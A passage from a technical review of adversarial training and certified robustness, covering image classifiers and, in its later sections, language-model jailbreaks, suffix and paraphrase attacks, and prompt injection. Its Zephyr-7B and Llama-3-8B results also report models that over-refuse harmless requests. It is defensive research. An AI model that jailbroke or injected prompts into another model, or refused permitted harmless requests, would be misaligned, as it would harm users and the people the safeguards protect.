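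The table shows their results for two MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units, at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The exact search could run for up to an hour on each linear program with on-off variables. Where it ran out of time, only a range is known.

| | Adversarial training | Training on the dual bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean error | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Error under projected gradient attack | 15.9% | 13.4% |
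| Exact search | 16.3% to 34.4% | 14.5% |
| Ceiling from the best triangle program | 61.6% | 17.2% |
| Ceiling from Wong and Kolter's dual | 71.3% | 18.3% |

For the adversarially trained network, even the best triangle program gives an upper bound on the error nearly four times the error that the attack found. Solving the same relaxation faster or more accurately can't close this gap. The network trained on the dual bound is about as robust under attack, but its upper bound is far lower because training favoured weights for which the relaxation is fairly tight.

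Semidefinite relaxations can get past the limit by accounting for several units in a layer at once. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one unit at a time, but as a function of all its separate inputs instead of their sum. On the networks tested, a fast algorithm based on this idea beat the best possible result with the triangle relaxation.

### Branch-and-bound

Verifiers now mostly get past the limit by splitting the problem. Branch-and-bound picks an unstable unit and considers two cases, one with the unit off and one with it on. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the verifier no longer needs the triangle relaxation for that unit and computes a new lower bound. If the bound is positive, that case is finished. Otherwise the verifier splits it again, continuing until every case has a positive bound or it finds an adversarial example.

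A single split is enough for the two cancelling units. Both return 0 if $x\le0$ and $x$ if $x\ge0$, so the floor in each case is 0.4, the true margin.

The method always finds the right answer given unlimited time, but the number of cases can double with each unstable unit. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) allowed the verifier 600 seconds per image. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 73.3% of images correctly under AutoAttack at a radius of 2/255, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. Many of the others may well be safe, but nobody can prove it in reasonable time. Good certificates therefore still require a network trained to be easy to verify.

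### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Training on interval bound propagation (IBP) produced better certified networks than training on tighter relaxations, even though Wong and Kolter had dismissed interval-type bounds as essentially vacuous. These bounds usually are vacuous for networks trained in other ways. But training only needs the bound to be tight for the final network, so a loose bound does no harm if the optimizer can find weights that make it tight.

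De Palma attributes the success of IBP to its relative smoothness and continuity. The network with one hidden unit shows how the floor from a tighter method can jump. Suppose the unit's input ranges from −1 to $u$. CROWN uses a slope of 0 if $u$ is below 1 and a slope of 1 if it is above. As $u$ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, CROWN's floor drops from 1 to −1, a jump that gradient steps can't account for. The true worst case doesn't change, and the interval floor stays at 1.

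*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites work which found that IBP training makes a network's bounds tighter as they pass through its layers, while training without IBP does not. However, pure IBP training restricts the network heavily and lowers its clean accuracy.

Most recent methods therefore mix IBP with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimizes

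$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{loss under attack}\;+\;\alpha\times\text{loss from interval floors}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole norm ball. Neither loss is a guaranteed ceiling on the worst case, so these methods give up the safety that Raghunathan and colleagues saw in training on an upper bound. They lose no guarantee in the end, because branch-and-bound checks the finished network independently of how it was trained.

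### Certified accuracy in 2026

Melis and colleagues add an adversarially trained teacher. Their method, AD-CERT, trains a network to give the same predictions on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, and adds the interval loss. The table compares it with other methods under max-norm perturbations. CC-Dist, De Palma's method, also uses a teacher but matches the teacher's internal features. TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 are reduced versions of ImageNet.

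| Dataset | Radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | AD-CERT | 98.9% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | IBP alone | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | IBP alone | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
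| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 28.2% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |

On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, certified accuracy rose from 65% (Raghunathan and colleagues) to 94% (Wong and Kolter), and is now close to 99%. On CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255, the newest ReLU network has barely higher certified accuracy than IBP alone. SortNet, whose layers can't amplify changes in the max norm, does better. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at this radius.

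The certified figures at 8/255 are far below the 73.7% accuracy under attack of RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network, but that network is much larger and was trained on far more data. Melis and colleagues' teacher is a fairer comparison because it has the same architecture as the certified network it teaches. The teacher has a clean accuracy of 73.6% and an accuracy of 42.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.7% and 36.7% for the certified network. Certification thus lowers clean accuracy by about 20 points and accuracy under attack by about 5. A better verifier could raise the certified accuracy of 35.8% by at most 0.9 points, because it can't exceed the accuracy under attack, so any large improvement has to come from training.

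Small differences between methods are hard to interpret. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several methods with the same automated search and compared the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Recent advances then looked much smaller than their inventors had claimed, especially at larger radii. SABR was generally better where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Results also depend on the implementation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-Dist certified 64.6% of images in De Palma's own tests but 59.8% when Melis and colleagues trained it with their teacher and software. That gap is ten times as large as AD-CERT's lead over De Palma's figure.

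## Which assumptions of the older theories adversarial training meets

Standard adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because it uses the loss at whatever perturbation a search finds. Certified training minimizes an upper bound. The older theories derived their guarantees from stronger assumptions: that the worst case can be computed, that the game has a saddle point, that one player minimizes the same payoff the other maximizes, that a solution for the sample also holds for the population, and that the planner knows the uncertainty set. No single theory needed all five, but each is problematic for deep networks.

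### Computing the worst case

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which is really an ascent, since it climbs the loss. It starts at a random point in the norm ball and repeats the step

$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_S\left[\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_S$ moves any point that has left $S$ to the nearest point inside. Every $\delta$ along the way is an allowed perturbation, so the loss there is never above the worst-case loss, but it can be far below. If the training loss is low, either the network is robust or the search has failed.

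*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear case of a failed search. At the end of training against one-step attacks, a CIFAR-10 network classified 94.2% of test images correctly under the one-step attack, 1.5% under ten steps of PGD, and none under a stronger attack. It classified only 75.4% of unaltered images correctly, so the one-step attack seemed to help it. Mądry and colleagues had seen similar behaviour and explained that one-step attacks produce such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can overfit to them.

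Their evidence for multi-step PGD is better. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The maxima it found were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist. If only one start in a million leads to a peak, 100,000 starts will miss it about 90% of the time. Small differences in loss can also matter. On MNIST, their network was 93.2% accurate against 40 steps from one start and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts.

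Many other defences did well in tests only because the search for adversarial examples failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven made gradients useless to an attacker. Some passed the image through a cleaning step that has no usable derivative. Because this step changes the image only slightly, an attacker can run the whole network and ignore the step only when computing the gradient. With this and similar methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

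Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke thirteen more defences, whose inventors had already tried attacks tailored to them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran it on 49 published models. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. One network's predictions had such high confidence that the gradient of its loss rounded to zero almost everywhere. Dividing the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change which class it predicts, made PGD work again.

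Adversarial training largely withstood later attacks. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and could not refute the original claims. AutoAttack lowered the figure to 44.0%. It also lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network from 89.6% to 88.5%, and the most effective of its four attacks on that network was a random search that uses no gradients.

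Adversarial training keeps the inner maximization as its goal but replaces the exact solution with a local search, which may not find the maximum. Each reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower that bound.

Robey, Chamon and colleagues tried to recover more of the theory in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021). They used duality to replace the search for the worst perturbation with a search for the worst probability distribution over perturbations. The average loss is linear in that distribution for any network. But a distribution over a ball in 3,072 dimensions is far more complicated than a single point, so in practice their algorithm has to sample from it. It does this by adding random noise to the gradient steps, and ordinary PGD is a special case. The algorithm produced a CIFAR-10 network with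 over 85% clean accuracy and over 50% accuracy under attack, but still with no guarantee of having found the worst case.

### A saddle point

The minimax theorems do not apply when the defender trains a single network, because the network's loss is neither convex in the parameters nor concave in the input. A defender who commits first does not need an equilibrium, so the more serious problem is that nothing guarantees that training gets close to the minimum.

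Each training step must change $\theta$ in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst perturbation gives such a direction, provided the loss is continuously differentiable and the perturbation is exactly the worst one. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds exactly, because ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima.

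If the search misses the worst attack, the learner can even change its parameter $\theta$ in the wrong direction. Suppose attack 1 causes a loss of $\theta$ and attack 2 a loss of $1-2\theta$. At $\theta=0.3$ the losses are 0.3 and 0.4, so the learner should raise $\theta$ to reduce the larger one. If the search finds only attack 1, the learner lowers $\theta$ instead. At $\theta=0.2$ the loss from attack 1 has dropped to 0.2, while the worst-case loss has risen to 0.6.

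In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, the loss under attack fell steadily during training. Small networks trained against PGD, however, learned to give every image the same label, even though ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the networks' limited capacity, and larger networks did better. Adversarial training keeps the order of play from the older theories but replaces the exact solution with alternating gradient steps, so there is no proof that the result is near the best network of that size.

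### One payoff for both players

Classification error ultimately matters to both players, but on any one image it is either 0 or 1, so it gives no useful gradient. Standard adversarial training therefore uses a smooth substitute for both players, such as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label.

Robey and colleagues argue in their 2023 paper that replacing classification error with cross-entropy is safe only for the defender. With logarithms to base 2, cross-entropy is never below the error, so a defender who lowers it also lowers an upper bound on the error, but an attacker who raises it may leave the error unchanged.

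For example, suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the right class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The second gives the right class 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51. Only the second causes a misclassification, but its cross-entropy (now with natural logarithms) is 0.71, compared with 2.21 for the first. An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy therefore picks the first and misses the adversarial example. Evaluating randomized ensembles by their average loss can go wrong in a similar way.

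A network that gives the right class more than half of the probability must classify the input correctly, and with ten classes, one that gives it less than a tenth must misclassify it. An attacker who finds the true maximum of the cross-entropy can therefore miss a misclassified input only if that maximum lies between $\log2\approx0.69$ and $\log10\approx2.30$. With two classes this cannot happen, but with 1,000 classes the upper end of the range rises to 6.91.

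Robey and colleagues give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class, the attacker searches for the perturbation that most raises that class's score relative to the right one, and uses the perturbation with the largest difference. The network makes an error if that difference is positive, and if it is negative and the searches are exact, no allowed perturbation can cause one. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the perturbed images, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

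When used as an attack, this method, called BETA, came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, with 30 steps per search compared with AutoAttack's 100. The next table shows the results of training with it. "Best" is the version of the network that did best on held-out images during training, and "last" is the final version. Auto-PGD is a PGD variant from AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size.

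| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | Under PGD, best | Under PGD, last | Under Auto-PGD, best | Under Auto-PGD, last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 46.7% | 39.9% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.9% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 41.3% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.7% | 45.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 50.0% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

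With ten steps, the best PGD and BETA networks are equally robust under Auto-PGD. Training with the shared cross-entropy payoff therefore loses little robustness if it stops at the right time, and BETA's main advantage is that its networks hardly deteriorate afterwards. Differences of a point or two mean little, because the last PGD network does better under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, which should be the weaker attack. The new payoff requires a separate search for every wrong class, which means nine searches per image for CIFAR-10 and 999 for ImageNet. Croce and Hein avoid this extra computation in their own targeted attacks by trying only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.

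### From the sample to the population

Training minimizes the average loss over a sample rather than over the whole population. In ordinary deep learning the difference is surprisingly harmless, since longer training seldom makes a network worse on new images. But in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that during adversarial training, the error under attack on test images is lowest shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rises while the error on training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting.

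| Dataset | Max-norm radius | Lowest test error under attack | At the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Early stopping was the simplest remedy and worked best. It involved holding out 1,000 training images, measuring the error under attack on them during training, and keeping the network that did best. With a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave a test error of 46.9%. The alternatives, each trained to the end, did worse: 53.0% and 55.2% with two standard penalties on large weights, 48.8% with random patches of the images masked out, and 49.1% with pairs of images blended together. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Combining early stopping with 500,000 additional images, labelled by an ordinary classifier,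 reduced the error to 40.2%.

Early stopping also accounted for much of the apparent algorithmic progress. The 43.4% error reported for TRADES came from a network saved before training ended. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, the error was 50.6%. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture.

The cause of this overfitting is still disputed. Robey and colleagues blame the shared cross-entropy payoff, because their BETA networks barely overfit. This is some evidence, but in their table the PGD network loses 6.8 points between its best and last versions under PGD and only 1.7 under Auto-PGD, so the size of the effect depends on the attack. The gain from extra images suggests a shortage of data, and both causes could contribute. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*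 that some large networks have almost no training error under attack and still do well on new data, if the classes are well separated and the perturbations suitably limited. Their proof constructs such networks but doesn't show that gradient descent would find one.

Adversarial training aims to minimize the average loss over the population, as in Wald's theory, but in practice it minimizes the average over a sample and uses held-out images to check the difference between the two. Substituting a sample does little direct harm, but testing on held-out images measures robustness only against the attack used in the test.

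### The uncertainty set for images

Adversarial training for images fixes the uncertainty set in advance, as the planner does, and usually uses a norm ball. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, and it remained robust within that radius but lost accuracy sharply just beyond it.

In planning, an oversized set makes a plan more expensive, but in adversarial training an oversized ball can also contain images whose correct label has changed. Training on such images would teach the network to give wrong answers. Mądry and colleagues show handwritten digits with Euclidean perturbations of 4.5 that could confuse a person.

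### The uncertainty set for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to carry out a harmful request it would normally refuse. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that an image classifier should keep its answer when the image changes slightly, whereas a language model should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. The natural uncertainty set is then all possible text.

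Nobody can search that set thoroughly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a request, and gradient steps can't move directly from one token to another. *MixAT* (2025) reports that R2D2, a method that searches for harmful suffixes during training, takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Researchers have therefore moved the adversary to a space where gradients work. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and continuous adversarial training perturbs these vectors. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective as

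$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(\tilde y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request with embeddings $E(x)$, $y$ is a harmful answer, $\tilde y$ is a safe one, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The perturbation $\delta^*$ makes the harmful answer as likely as possible while moving each token's embedding by at most $\varepsilon$. The last term uses ordinary questions $x'$ and answers $y'$ to keep the model useful. The attacker's objective depends only on the harmful answer, while the learner's also rewards safe answers and usefulness, so this game isn't zero-sum either.

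Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations. The version in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) takes 16 gradient steps and limits the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 6, at the embeddings and three deeper layers. It is unclear which prompts, if any, correspond to perturbations within that limit. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes this training more efficient by adjusting only a small part of the model, and finds that the adjustments should avoid the very late layers.

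Most points in the ball of embeddings match no text, and a paraphrase of a request can lie far outside the ball, so the ball neither contains the set of dangerous prompts nor lies inside it. In certified training, the relaxation only adds to the adversary's options, so a low loss against the relaxed adversary guarantees a low loss against the real one. A low loss over the embedding ball would give no such guarantee, even if the search were perfect, because the ball leaves out some dangerous prompts.

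Tests of the language model Zephyr-7B show how much the results depend on the set. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. Its last column gives the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Trained against | Paraphrase attack | Suffix attack | At least one of seven attacks | XSTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
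| Nothing | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65.0% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding ball | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Embedding ball around paraphrases (MixAT) | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Training on suffixes or on paraphrases protects the model mainly against the attack used in training. Training on perturbations within the embedding ball gives some protection against both. MixAT paraphrases a request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, which protects the model much better than either step alone.

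Fu and Wang address why training on perturbed embeddings should help against attacks in real text. They prove that, for a simplified transformer solving regression problems, a larger perturbation radius in the embedding space lowers the bound on the error under attack. But the inputs in their model are vectors of real numbers, so the theorem does not cover the main difficulty, the discreteness of text. The theory still suggested adding a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, which gave a better balance of robustness and usefulness in tests on six language models.

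Training on embedding attacks does not always help. *SecPO* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. Attacks succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after six versions of embedding-space training, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of text attacks. These tests covered one model and one training method. The paper uses text attacks in its remaining experiments, partly because real attackers supply text rather than arbitrary vectors.

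Hu and colleagues trace another weakness to the training sample. Adversarially trained models still comply with some harmful requests when a user translates them or puts them in the past tense, because the training prompts cover so little of natural language. To address this, they use a second language model to generate prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. They prove that the average loss on generated prompts differs from the average on real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ bounds the loss and $\varepsilon$ is now the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts. Nobody can measure that distance for natural language. Hu and colleagues also keep only the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, a selection the theorem doesn't cover.

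They also set the radius of the embedding ball to infinity and limit the attacker only by the number of steps. An exact search over unlimited perturbations could presumably make the model give almost any answer, so the method depends on an inexact search. In the older theories, the planner chooses the set and an algorithm finds the worst case within it, whereas here the algorithm itself determines the set. Even so, the models were considerably more robust than those trained on fixed sets of prompts.

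One part of robust optimization carries over exactly to adversarial training. The second adversary in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* reweights the training examples. Its payoff is linear in the weights, so duality reduces its problem to a search for a single number. With one training method, the reweighting cut the average attack success rate on Mistral-7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one variant reduced the rate to zero, but a model that refuses everything would also reach zero, and this one passed only 65% of a test with harmless questions.

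### Robustness without a guarantee

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that attackers can't compute the worst case either. Mądry and colleagues compare their approach to cryptography, which protects against adversaries with limited rather than unlimited computing power. Years of stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 network by less than two points from the 45.8% they measured, which supports the comparison. Guarantees also have a drawback, since the certified network of Melis and colleagues was less accurate than its uncertified teacher even under attack.

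Athalye and colleagues object that a defender has to rule out every attack, while an attacker needs only one that works. Passing known attacks is therefore good evidence only if many capable people have tried to break the same defence under the same rules. They have done so for years with the best-known image classifiers, but the evidence for language models is thinner. *MixAT* and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* each measure attack success on 40 harmful requests. Even if an attack fails on all 40, its true success rate could be as high as 7%, and that figure covers only known attacks.
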